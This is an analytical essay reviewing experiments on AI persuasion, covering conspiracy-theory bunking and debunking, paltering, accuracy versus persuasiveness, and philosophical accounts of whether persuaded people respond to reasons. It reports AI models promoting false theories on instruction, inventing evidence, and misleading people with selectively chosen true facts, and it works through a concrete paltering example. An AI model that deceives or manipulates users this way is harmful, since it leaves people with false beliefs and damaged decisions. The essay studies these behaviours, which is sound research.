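The accurate AI still moved people toward false beliefs in most of its conversations. Its claims were false 5.9% of the time, which is fewer than one clearly false claim in a typical conversation, so falsehoods cannot explain much of the effect.

Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. Suppose an assistant wants the user from the earlier example to put her savings into her friend's restaurant. It tells her that the previous restaurant on the site traded for twenty years, that her friend trained under a well-known chef, and that two hundred new flats are going up across the road. These claims are all true, and a fact-checker who went through them one by one would find nothing wrong. But the assistant does not mention that the previous restaurant lost money for its final six years, that the friend left the chef's kitchen after a month,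 or that the flats will not be ready until the lease is nearly over.

Costello and colleagues describe the AI's method similarly. It can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that would explain them, and place true claims side by side so that they seem to imply something false. They suggest that the local truth of each claim may be only weakly related to the global truth of the conclusion.

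GPT-4o also paltered when it was free to lie, since most of the claims it made for conspiracy theories were still accurate. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy in each experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. These increases were not far from the average for all the bunking conversations in each experiment.

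This comparison is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign some conversations to be more accurate than others. The theories for which GPT-4o could find plenty of true material may have been more believable to begin with. The researchers also infer paltering from accurate claims and false conclusions, without testing which omissions misled people. An experiment could test this by restoring the missing context for half of the participants and seeing whether the effect disappeared for them.

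### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the researchers ran a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, on newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All four had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the four usually followed the instructions.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory when told to | False claims when bunking | Rise in belief from bunking (points) | Fall in belief from debunking (points) |
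|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

Most of these effects are much larger than GPT-4o's. The newer models also wrote about twice as much, around 2,580 words per conversation. Some models moved people more easily toward the truth, and others more easily toward falsehood.

When Gemini 3 Pro promoted a theory, nearly nine in ten of its claims were false, yet people believed the theory 16 points more on average after talking to it. Claude made far fewer false claims and had the largest bunking effect, but the three models in the table are too few to show whether false claims make a case less persuasive. The models also differ in many other ways, and Gemini more often declined to promote the theory.

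GPT-5.2, by contrast, promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In most of the rest it argued against the theory, and in some it refused. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to persuade. As with the accurate version of GPT-4o, the protection came from what the model would and would not argue, whether or not people could have spotted a bad argument themselves.

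Debunking did have much more effect than bunking on what people were willing to post. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by about 22. When Claude and Grok did the bunking, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance.

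Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. To be cautious in this way, a person only has to know that other people look down on the theory, and doesn't have to detect a false claim. The gap between debunking and bunking was just as large among participants whose own belief had not moved in the AI's direction, which also suggests that the gap depends on something other than how convincing they found the AI's case.

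The researchers also pooled all four experiments to see who was easiest to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their views more in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. Nobody heard both sides from a persuasive AI, so these results come from comparing similar people who heard opposite cases, and do not show that any particular person would have followed the AI either way.

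### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Political questions often have no agreed right answer, but researchers can still check the claims a persuader makes. In their 2025 study of British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims by AI models and rated 81% of them accurate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

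When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other, less persuasive instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly. The newer post-training that had made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Selecting the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive reduced accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

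The researchers assigned these instructions, model versions and selection methods at random, so the differences between them caused both the increase in persuasiveness and the drop in accuracy. But the drop in accuracy may not have caused the increase in persuasiveness. A model pushed to produce many facts may persuade people because it gives so many, and make more mistakes because it runs out of facts it can state reliably.

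Two further results favour this second explanation. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. And when they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. That test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

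The same study shows why judging what a listener has learned takes more than counting falsehoods. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive methods would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average AI in the study made fewer than 6, with 16% inaccurate. Listeners to the more persuasive AI would therefore hear about three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

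Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders examined whether listeners notice inaccuracy. After each conversation, participants rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

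Accuracy also did not seem to affect how far people moved, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If people had been discounting the inaccurate claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total number of claims did. Instead, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between groups of persuaders, while the total accounted for 89%.

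These 2026 findings about accuracy are all correlations, because the researchers did not tell some persuaders to be accurate and others to lie. Persuaders who made more false claims may also have been more vivid or more confident, which could have made up for false claims being less persuasive. It would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel so neatly, but the study cannot rule it out.

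### Support and accuracy

A person can respond to how well a claim supports a conclusion without being able to tell whether the claim is true. People are sensitive to support if they are moved more by claims that would, if true, better support the conclusion, and sensitive to accuracy if true claims move them more than false ones.

Suppose the assistant tells the user that the restaurant's landlord can end the lease with a month's notice. If she gives this more weight than a remark about the colour of the awning, she shows sensitivity to support, whether or not the lease contains such a clause. To show sensitivity to accuracy, she would also have to give the claim less weight if it were false, and the conversation may give her no sign that it is.

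People seem to respond somewhat to how well a claim is supported, but how much is uncertain. The firmest finding is that a case with evidence persuades better than one without. In the earlier experiment with eight versions of the debunking conversation, most of the effect disappeared when the AI could not use evidence and reasoning. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found a similar pattern among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations in which an AI fact-checked the participant's own claims reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong.

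Both results come from randomised comparisons, but they don't show whether people judged how strong the evidence was or only noticed that there was some. The accurate bunking conversations come closer to testing this, since people heard roughly as many claims as before, though presumably weaker ones, and changed their beliefs less. That result is exploratory, however, and the fairest version of the comparison is only just statistically significant. Costello and colleagues also cite older research in which strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones. A direct test is still missing, in which an AI makes equally confident, equally detailed claims that differ only in how much they would prove.

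The evidence that people have little sensitivity to accuracy is stronger. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, false claims were five times as common in the bunking conversations as in the debunking ones, yet both moved people equally far. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro persuaded people with cases that were mostly false. The political correlations, from another country and on other subjects, support the same conclusion. None of these studies varied the truth of individual claims while holding everything else fixed, so people could still have a modest preference for true claims. That preference would have to be too small to give the truth a consistent advantage, except perhaps in the largest changes of mind.

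All of these findings apply to people in the middle of a conversation, on subjects they knew they were unsure about. The median GPT-4o conversation about conspiracy theories lasted between five and six minutes, which leaves little time to check a dozen claims. Costello and colleagues likewise attribute their results to people's inability to check facts while they are talking.

People may judge a chatbot's claims better when they have help checking them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the chatbot's answers made them more sceptical. Similarly, the user can work out during the conversation that a month's notice would be a good reason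 to keep her savings, but she has to read the lease to learn whether the landlord can give it.

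## How much does one change of mind tell an observer?

An observer learns fairly little from a single change of mind, and less the better the persuader is. Suppose he knows that the user dropped her restaurant plan after talking to an assistant, but he hasn't read the lease. To judge whether the plan was bad, he needs to know how often people drop bad plans after such conversations and how often they drop good ones.

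The likelihood ratio compares two such rates by measuring how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If a medical test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Doctors then multiply the odds they would have given before the test by this ratio, a rule set out in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*. Even odds of disease become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If only one patient in ten has the disease, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or 25%.

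A likelihood ratio of 1 should leave the observer's belief unchanged. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* roughly classes a ratio between 1 and 2 as minimal evidence, between 2 and 5 as small, and above 10 as large and often conclusive.

### A quiz with a hidden persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that supplies both rates, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of the 1,242 Americans they recruited, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether Darwin made his scientific voyage on the *Beagle*. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong was first on the moon. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

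Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The others discussed every question by text, half of them with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and half with a human. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader, at random, to steer the taker toward the right or the wrong answer. Takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful. The most accurate takers and the most persuasive humans earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic pay.

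Takers went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it steered them right and 45.7% of the time when it steered them wrong. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. For human persuaders the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of 2.4. If an observer starts from even odds and sees a taker agree, the probability that the steering was right rises to 66% with Claude and 71% with a human. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, but agreement with it was weaker evidence that the steering was right, because its advantage over them was larger when it steered people wrong.

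An observer learns more from a refusal than from a decision to follow the persuader. Takers refused to follow Claude 11.4% of the time when it steered them toward the correct answer and 54.3% of the time when it steered them toward a wrong one, so a refusal was 4.8 times as likely when the steering was wrong. With human persuaders the ratio was 4.3. If the steering was equally likely to be right or wrong to begin with, a refusal raises the probability that it was wrong to 83% with Claude and 81% with a human.

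### People who already knew the answer

Much of the agreement in these figures came from people who would have given the same answer without being persuaded. Someone who already knew that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon counts as having gone along with Claude if Claude argued for Armstrong. Participants answered 70.2% of questions correctly on their own, 82.4% with Claude's help, and 55.1% when Claude misled them. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, raising it to 78.0% when they helped and lowering it to 62.4% when they misled.

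Even a persuader with no influence would therefore seem to get more agreement when steering people toward the right answer. The table shows how far real persuaders depart from that baseline. It leaves out the forecasts because the researchers scored agreement on those against a recent trend rather than what later happened. It includes DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that Liu and colleagues tested in a follow-up.

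| Persuader | Agreement when steering right | Agreement when steering wrong | Ratio for agreement | Ratio for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (takers working alone) | about 80% | about 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Paid humans | 89.8% | 28.2% | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% | 2.4 | 10.1 |

The figures in the first row follow from the changes in accuracy that the researchers report. When a taker's answer matches the persuader's, the match is better evidence that the persuader was right if she never heard the persuader than if they had talked. Her answer is evidence because it draws on her own knowledge, so it is weaker evidence when a persuader can override that knowledge. Refusal becomes more informative for the same reason. Hardly anyone rejected Claude's answer when it was right, so a person who did reject it had probably spotted an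 error.

The follow-up had 559 new participants and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Participants working alone got 75.3% right, compared with 83.6% when DeepSeek steered them toward correct answers and 57.8% when it steered them toward incorrect ones. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the table compares DeepSeek with humans from the earlier experiment. DeepSeek was reliably more persuasive than those humans only when steering people toward incorrect answers.

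These ratios also changed during the quiz. Claude's success rate started about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders' and fell by about a point with each question, while the humans' rate stayed level. DeepSeek's lead shrank in much the same way. Nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, where agreement with it fell by about 1.6 points per question. If that decline was steady, agreement with Claude when it argued for the wrong answer fell from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the last, and the likelihood ratio for agreement rose from about 1.7 to 2.3.

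Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount the AI after noticing that it was arguing for a wrong answer. Takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with it less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. But the AI models also repeated phrases more than humans did, and takers may instead have tired of the style.

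### Counting only the people who changed their minds

An assistant that offers counter-arguments is talking to someone who disagrees with it, so the quiz figures overstate how strong its evidence would be. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases where a person's first answer matched the AI's advice, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

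Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded people's answers both before and after the conversation. In their fourth experiment, participants answered a series of questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer and was right half the time.

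GPT-5 changed people's minds in 78% of these conversations when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. For the human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. A change of mind was therefore only 1.24 times as likely when GPT-5 was right as when it was wrong, compared with a likelihood ratio of 1.97 for the humans. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, seeing it change someone's mind raises that to 55%. These estimates rest on fewer than 150 conversations for each kind of adviser, and the difference between GPT-5 and the humans could be due to chance, although it is in the same direction as in the quiz.

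How sure the person was beforehand also matters. Jones and colleagues pooled AI conversations from four experiments and estimated how often people switched to the AI's answer at different levels of initial confidence. Among people who were 50% confident, 83% of those who had been wrong switched, as did 82% of those who had been right, so an observer could learn almost nothing from a switch about who had been right. Among people who were 90% confident, the figures were 77% and 60%, a ratio of about 1.3, because confidence reduced switching much more among people who had been right.

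### From the claim to the person

All of these ratios concern whether the persuader's claim is true. A designer who wants to check a user's autonomy is instead asking whether the user responds to reasons or is merely susceptible. No experiment has measured how often each kind of person yields, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose a persuader of modest skill makes a good argument against the restaurant. A responsive user sees the point and yields 60% of the time. A susceptible user, who is moved by the speaker's skill, yields only 30% of the time because this speaker has little. Yielding then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of responsiveness, which raises an observer's probability that the user is responsive from 50% to 67%. If a brilliant persuader makes the same argument, the responsive user might yield 95% of the time and the susceptible user 90%. The ratio falls to 1.06,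 and the observer's probability rises only from 50% to 51%.

How often susceptible users yield limits how much a change of mind can tell an observer. If they yield 90% of the time, responsive users can be at most 100/90, or about 1.11, times as likely to yield, even if they always do. Agreement is informative only if a susceptible user had a fair chance of not yielding.

A defender of the autonomy check could reply that an AI may be more persuasive because it gives better reasons. If so, it might raise the responsive user's rate to 90% and leave the susceptible user's at 30%, which would make agreement more informative, with a ratio of 3. But in the quiz, Claude's lead over humans was 3.5 points when it steered people toward correct answers and 10.3 points when it steered them toward wrong ones. If the lead came from better reasons, it should have been larger for correct answers.

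Part of that gap arises because takers already agreed with correct steering so often that Claude had little room to improve. After Liu and colleagues removed the 12 questions that almost everyone could answer alone, Claude still led by under 3 points for right answers and nearly 10 for wrong ones. Claude also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words got more agreement. This is only a correlation, but a susceptible person would respond to certainty at least as readily as a responsive one.

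Current AI systems do not always reach the hypothetical ceiling of persuading everyone. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 37% of people kept their own answer when GPT-5 argued for a wrong one. Systems come much closer to the ceiling on questions people are unsure about. In the second experiment, an earlier OpenAI model persuaded people 89% of the time on such questions, and did no better when arguing for true answers than for false ones.

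### Whether the argument was good

If the argument was bad, a change of mind suggests susceptibility instead. A responsive user should mostly resist a bad argument, while a susceptible user yields as often as before because the argument's quality makes no difference to her. The next table extends the invented numbers, starting from even odds in each case.

| Invented case | Responsive user yields | Susceptible user yields | Chance she is responsive if she yields | Chance she is responsive if she refuses |
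|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument, modest persuader | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Good argument, brilliant persuader | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Bad argument, modest persuader | 10% | 30% | 25% | 56% |
| Modest persuader, argument equally likely to be good or bad | 35% | 30% | 54% | 48% |

The last row describes an observer who cannot tell whether the argument was any good. Even with a modest persuader, neither agreement nor refusal changes his estimate by more than a few points. He therefore needs an independent view of the argument before he can learn much about the user from a change of mind. If he forms his view by listening to the same persuader, he may be no better able to judge the argument than the user is.

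Fischer and Ravizza require an understandable pattern of responses across possible cases, and a single response is one point in that pattern. The responsive user and the susceptible user both drop the restaurant plan when they hear about the ruinous lease. They differ in what they would have done if the assistant had objected just as fluently to the colour of the awning. The conversation did not include that test, so measuring it better would not tell the two users apart.

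Research on AI advice applies the same standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, so a person who follows good advice must also reject bad advice to meet the definition. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people's scores on a measure of appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when the AI's advice came with more detail and explanation. This happened because people became more willing to follow the AI, which was right three times out of four, although they became no better at spotting its mistakes.

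Group averages also don't show how discerning any particular person is. Takers agreed with Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Those averages would arise if every taker were moderately discerning, but also if 43% of takers agreed with Claude exactly when it was right, 46% always agreed and 11% never did. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since individual takers agreed with Claude on 10% to 100% of their questions. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* similarly warns doctors that a test's likelihood ratio varies with the setting and with the patient's age and sex.

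### The assistant as persuader and judge

An assistant that argues with a user to check her autonomy can misjudge her if it takes agreement to show that she can weigh reasons and refusal to show that she can't. The assistant presumably thinks its own argument is good, so it will interpret every conversation using the first two rows of the table. When its argument is bad, it will wrongly conclude that the users it misled can weigh reasons and that those who noticed the mistake can't.

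Doctors who assess whether patients can make their own decisions face the same temptation. Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues interviewed eight Swedish psychiatrists for *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* (2015). Some took a psychiatric patient's acceptance of treatment as a sign of capacity, and typically assumed that a patient who rejected it lacked capacity. One said that asking for medication despite delusions was itself "a sort of decisional capacity". By contrast, they tended to see a physically ill patient who turned down sensible treatment as unwise but capable. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* describes a similar habit in busy hospitals, where doctors often presume capacity unless the patient refuses treatment or shows obvious signs of impairment.

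Someone judging a patient's competence can openly rely on their own opinion of the patient's choice. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* describes a survey about patients who wanted assisted suicide instead of life-saving chemotherapy. About 16% of the physicians surveyed said they would have to be personally convinced that assisted suicide was the best option before deeming the patient competent. *'Radical Interpretation' and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* argues against this kind of test in psychiatry because diagnoses and treatments are often controversial. A patient may disbelieve a doctor because illness has cut her off from reality, or because she is assessing expert advice critically, as people naturally do.

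An assistant has an additional reason to be careful, because a refusal is evidence that its own argument may be wrong. Suppose it is right nine times out of ten. If a refusal were as strong a sign of error as it was with Claude in the quiz, a single one should lower the assistant's confidence that it is right from 90% to 65%. That drop is probably too large here, since many quiz takers knew the answer. If we use the figures for people who had disagreed with GPT-5 from the start, the assistant's confidence should fall to 84%. The user may also know things about her own life that the assistant doesn't, such as that her parents would support her if the restaurant failed.

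Refusing to change one's mind is also a poor sign of a weak thinker. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. An assistant that counted refusals against people would have penalized this group slightly more often. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no such difference to how easily people were persuaded.

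Agreement is weaker evidence of responsiveness to reasons if the assistant kept trying after a refusal. Suppose the modest persuader with a good argument makes up to four attempts, and each has a 60% chance of success with a responsive user and a 30% chance with a susceptible one (both figures are invented). By the end, 97% of responsive users and 76% of susceptible users will have agreed, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.3. People also agree because they are tired or want to be polite, and both become more likely the longer the assistant keeps arguing.

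## Can a person misled by false claims still be responding to reasons?

Someone who believes invented evidence can still reason well from it. Suppose the user drops her plan because the assistant falsely told her that the landlord can end the lease with a month's notice. She is wrong about the lease, but she correctly understands what such a lease would mean for an investor.

A juror who is misled by forged evidence can still be responding to reasons. The prosecution produces a forged bank statement, good enough to fool the court's own expert, which says that the defendant received £20,000 the day after a warehouse burned down. The juror votes to convict. We would not conclude that she cannot follow evidence, or that she would convict anyone the prosecutor accused. We would think less of her as a juror if she had ignored the statement.

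In the bunking experiments, an AI that was free to invent evidence moved people about as far toward false beliefs as toward true ones. Inferring that these people were merely susceptible is risky, because people who weighed every claim carefully but couldn't check any of them would respond the same way, as long as the invented evidence looked about as strong as the real evidence.

### Apparent reasons and real ones

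In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) distinguishes what a person has reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for her to do, which depends on her beliefs. If Parfit wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. Conversely, if a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know this, you have most reason to take it but would be irrational to do so.

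On Parfit's definition, a person has an apparent reason when she believes something that, if true, would give her a real reason. People are rational insofar as they respond to reasons or apparent reasons, so the juror and the user both count as rational.

This standard may be too generous. *Inherited Irrationality* (2009) discusses Parfit's later example of a man who irrationally believes that smoking is good for his health and therefore wants to smoke. Parfit counts the desire as rational because the belief, if true, would justify it. The objection is that the man's evidence gives him every reason not to smoke, so smoking would be foolish whether or not he realises it. Likewise, if someone irrationally believes one thing and validly infers another from it, the conclusion has no rational support.

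The objection does not apply to the juror, who had good evidence that the statement was genuine. But suppose the user has seen the lease, knows that it has ten clauses, and still believes the assistant when it tells her that clause 14 lets the landlord evict tenants at a month's notice. Parfit can say that she responds rationally to an irrational belief when she withdraws her money, but if the objection is right, her decision is as irrational as her belief.

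Lord (2013) defends the stricter view that being rational means responding correctly to the real reasons one possesses. A person possesses a reason if she is in a position to know the relevant fact and is disposed to treat it as a reason. Only facts can be reasons, so the invented clause is not one. This may seem to imply that people who rely on falsehoods can never be rational.

Lord avoids this result by finding the reason in a related fact. In one of Lord's examples, a demon deceives Pam about almost everything in the outside world. She seems to see a red table, but there is no table. It is still a fact that there appears to be one, and this is a good reason for her to believe there is a table, since she knows of nothing that suggests an illusion. Lord takes the idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who observes that truths can make a falsehood probable, "as when someone is skillfully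 framed for a crime". The juror's real reason is that the payment appears in a document that looks like a bank statement and has been examined by an expert. The user's real reason is that the assistant told her about the clause.

Lord also requires a person to hold the belief because of the reasons that support it. If you yawn, that is a reason to think you slept badly. Someone who thinks so only because it is Tuesday and they have an unfounded theory that you never sleep on Mondays is not rational, even if they could plainly see you yawn. This requirement poses a problem for people who have believed a falsehood. If a friend asks the user why she withdrew, she will cite the landlord's nonexistent power to evict, and probably won't mention the fact that the assistant made its remark. Lord considers this a bigger problem than finding suitable facts, but argues that deceived people can meet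 this requirement too.

Some falsehoods barely affect the conclusion. Lord discusses a man who reads 2:58 on his trusted watch and concludes he won't be late for a meeting at seven. The watch is two minutes fast, yet he seems to know he has plenty of time. Similarly, if the assistant says the restaurant lost £41,000 last year when it actually lost £39,000, the user's conclusion is as good as it would have been with the true figure. Counting inaccurate claims can therefore overstate how badly a persuader has misled someone.

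When the falsehood does matter, the user's rationality depends, in Lord's view, on how good a reason the assistant's testimony gave her. In Parfit's view, her decision can be rational even if she had no good reason to believe the assistant.

### Whether competence includes spotting a fake

Susan Wolf ties responsibility to normative competence, which includes the ability to tell good reasons from bad. An invented clause is not a good reason, but the user could not tell that it was invented. Whether this counts against her competence depends on whether that ability includes telling true claims from false ones.

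Wolf speaks of acting in accordance with the True as well as the Good, so on a strict reading a juror deceived by a forgery is not competent. But her competence would then depend on the forger's skill, even if nothing about her changed. On a lenient reading, competence only requires knowing what would follow if the facts were as they seem. Someone who believed everything she read could then be fully competent, which is also hard to accept.

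An ability with limits still seems to be an ability. A cashier who catches ordinary counterfeit notes can tell real money from fake, even if a perfect copy would fool her. By this standard, a competent user of an AI assistant catches the fabrications that a reasonably careful person could catch, such as a reference to the fourteenth clause of a ten-clause lease. When she can't test a claim on the spot, her competence depends on what she does next. Someone who believes the assistant for six minutes and reads the lease that evening may be no less competent than someone who doubted it at once.

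Even on the strict reading, a user who acted on an undetectable fabrication would presumably not be to blame, because Wolf holds people responsible for going wrong only when they could have done better.

### Weighing an argument and trusting a source

When the user accepted the assistant's case, she took its word that the lease contained the clause, and she judged what the clause would mean for her savings. These are different mechanisms, and a person can be good at one and careless with the other.

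Suppose someone gives a conspiracy theory a 50% chance of being true, and an assistant describes a leaked memo in which officials confess. She judges that a genuine memo should raise the chance to 95% and an invented one should leave it at 50%. If she is 90% sure the memo is genuine, she should end up at 90.5%, which is 0.9 × 95 plus 0.1 × 50. If she is only 20% sure, she should end up at 59%. She weighs the memo the same way in both cases, and the results differ only because she trusts the assistant more in the first.

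The same arithmetic can sometimes show that a person trusted too much. One participant in the bunking experiments went from 49% to 99% confidence in a theory after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. Even if that evidence would have proved the theory had it been real, that change makes sense only if the participant was about 98% sure that GPT-4o was telling the truth. Additional claims from GPT-4o would not have justified much more confidence, because if it was inventing evidence, everything it said was suspect.

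Most participants moved much less. In the first experiment, average belief started at about 55 and rose by 13.6 points after bunking. If genuine evidence of this kind would have justified 95% belief, an average person could move that far by giving it only about a one-in-three chance of being genuine. This is hardly blind faith, although the average may combine a few people who believed everything with many who believed almost nothing.

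These calculations assume that people weighed the evidence at all. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, points out that a message can contain arguments and still persuade for an unrelated reason, such as that its conclusion suits the listener's politics. The listener's politics may also make an argument seem stronger than it otherwise would.

McKenna also separates the persuader's method from the rationality of the listener's response. By Mitchell and Douglas's definition, an AI that makes up all its evidence does not rationally persuade anyone, because falsehoods are not reasons. But the person who believed the AI may still have responded rationally.

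People can also trust a source for good reasons without consciously thinking about those reasons. McKenna, drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, gives the example of a company that automatically enrols new staff in its pension scheme. Enrolment works as a recommendation, so staff who have evidence that the company isn't trying to exploit them respond to a reason when they stay in the scheme. By contrast, a picture of a fly in a urinal improves men's aim without giving them any reason to aim better. An AI's fluency might work either way. A user could treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, in which case she would stop relying on it if she learned that the AI was equally fluent about things it had invented. Or it could make her feel surer whatever she knew about the AI.

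### When a person cannot rank the arguments

Weighing arguments takes knowledge that people often lack. In *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) replies to Mitchell and Douglas with the example of someone who looks online for a healthier diet. This person, who is not a medical expert, finds one camp that recommends a lot of fat and another that recommends a lot of carbohydrate. A key part of their dispute is which blood marker is the better guide to health, LDL cholesterol or the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol. Both camps cite scientific studies.

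Marin thinks it would be rational for the reader to side with either camp, and that her change of mind would count as rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's conditions. But since the reader cannot judge how strong the reasons are, small accidents, such as which camp gets to her first, decide which side she takes. Her diet then changes radically, with long-term and possibly disastrous effects on her health.

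The reader responds to reasons to some degree. She would presumably reject a third camp that told people to eat according to their star signs and cited no studies. So she can tell a case with scientific support from one without any, which is a coarse pattern of the kind Fischer and Ravizza look for. Between the two serious camps, however, she responds only to the presence of reasons, not their strength. If the other camp had reached her first, its studies would have persuaded her just as well, even if they were much weaker.

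Marin's claim that either choice is rational is more convincing for what the reader eats than for what she believes. She has to eat something, and if she can't rank the diets, she may as well try the one she heard about first. But she doesn't have to form an opinion about blood markers, and once she knows that a rival camp has its own studies, she has no good grounds for confidence in either marker. If she tries a diet while remaining unsure, chance has only determined what she eats, but if she becomes convinced, she has treated the order in which she read things as evidence.

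The juror with the forged bank statement seems to respond to reasons better than the reader, even though the reader may never have come across a false claim. The juror would have been much less persuaded by a statement showing a payment of £20, whereas the strength of the studies made no difference to the reader. It would therefore be a mistake to sort people into responsive and susceptible by whether the claims that persuaded them were true.

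### Trusting the wrong source for good reasons

People who can't rank the arguments can instead consider whom to trust. Levy (2022) argues in *Bad Beliefs* that most people form most of their opinions on difficult subjects this way, and that doing so is rational even when it leads them badly astray. Levy defines a bad belief as one that contradicts the relevant experts even though the evidence or the experts' opinion is widely available. The main example is climate change denial.

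When people are misled by false claims, many psychologists blame bias or mental shortcuts. Levy thinks the resulting beliefs come mainly from "genuinely and wholly rational processes" working on misleading material. Levy compares these people to a traveller who gets lost because pranksters have tampered with the map from the tourist office. The traveller read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it, so the fault lies in the map.

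Levy's argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people are responding to it. Many people who accept evolution understand little of the theory and believe it because scientists do. According to Levy, people who deny climate change are doing much the same thing, but they defer to unreliable sources.

Levy argues that the usual signs of expertise are too easy to fake to protect people from being misled. These signs include recognition from other experts, a good record, the ability to answer opponents, honesty about mistakes and conflicts of interest, and agreement with the consensus. Climate sceptics set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format of those from the real intergovernmental panel. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material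 that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Levy concludes that it is unreasonable to expect ordinary people to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones under these conditions.

Levy's examples are people and institutions, but we can look for the same signs in an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory. It does very well at answering opponents, since it can reply to any objection in seconds, but this is little evidence that it is right, because it can do the same for the opposite side. It may also have a good record with the user, perhaps having helped her with tax forms and recipes for a year and rarely been wrong. That record is evidence, but it comes from conversations in which nobody had told the AI to promote a falsehood. If someone now has, she is like the traveller whose map came from a normally reliable office.

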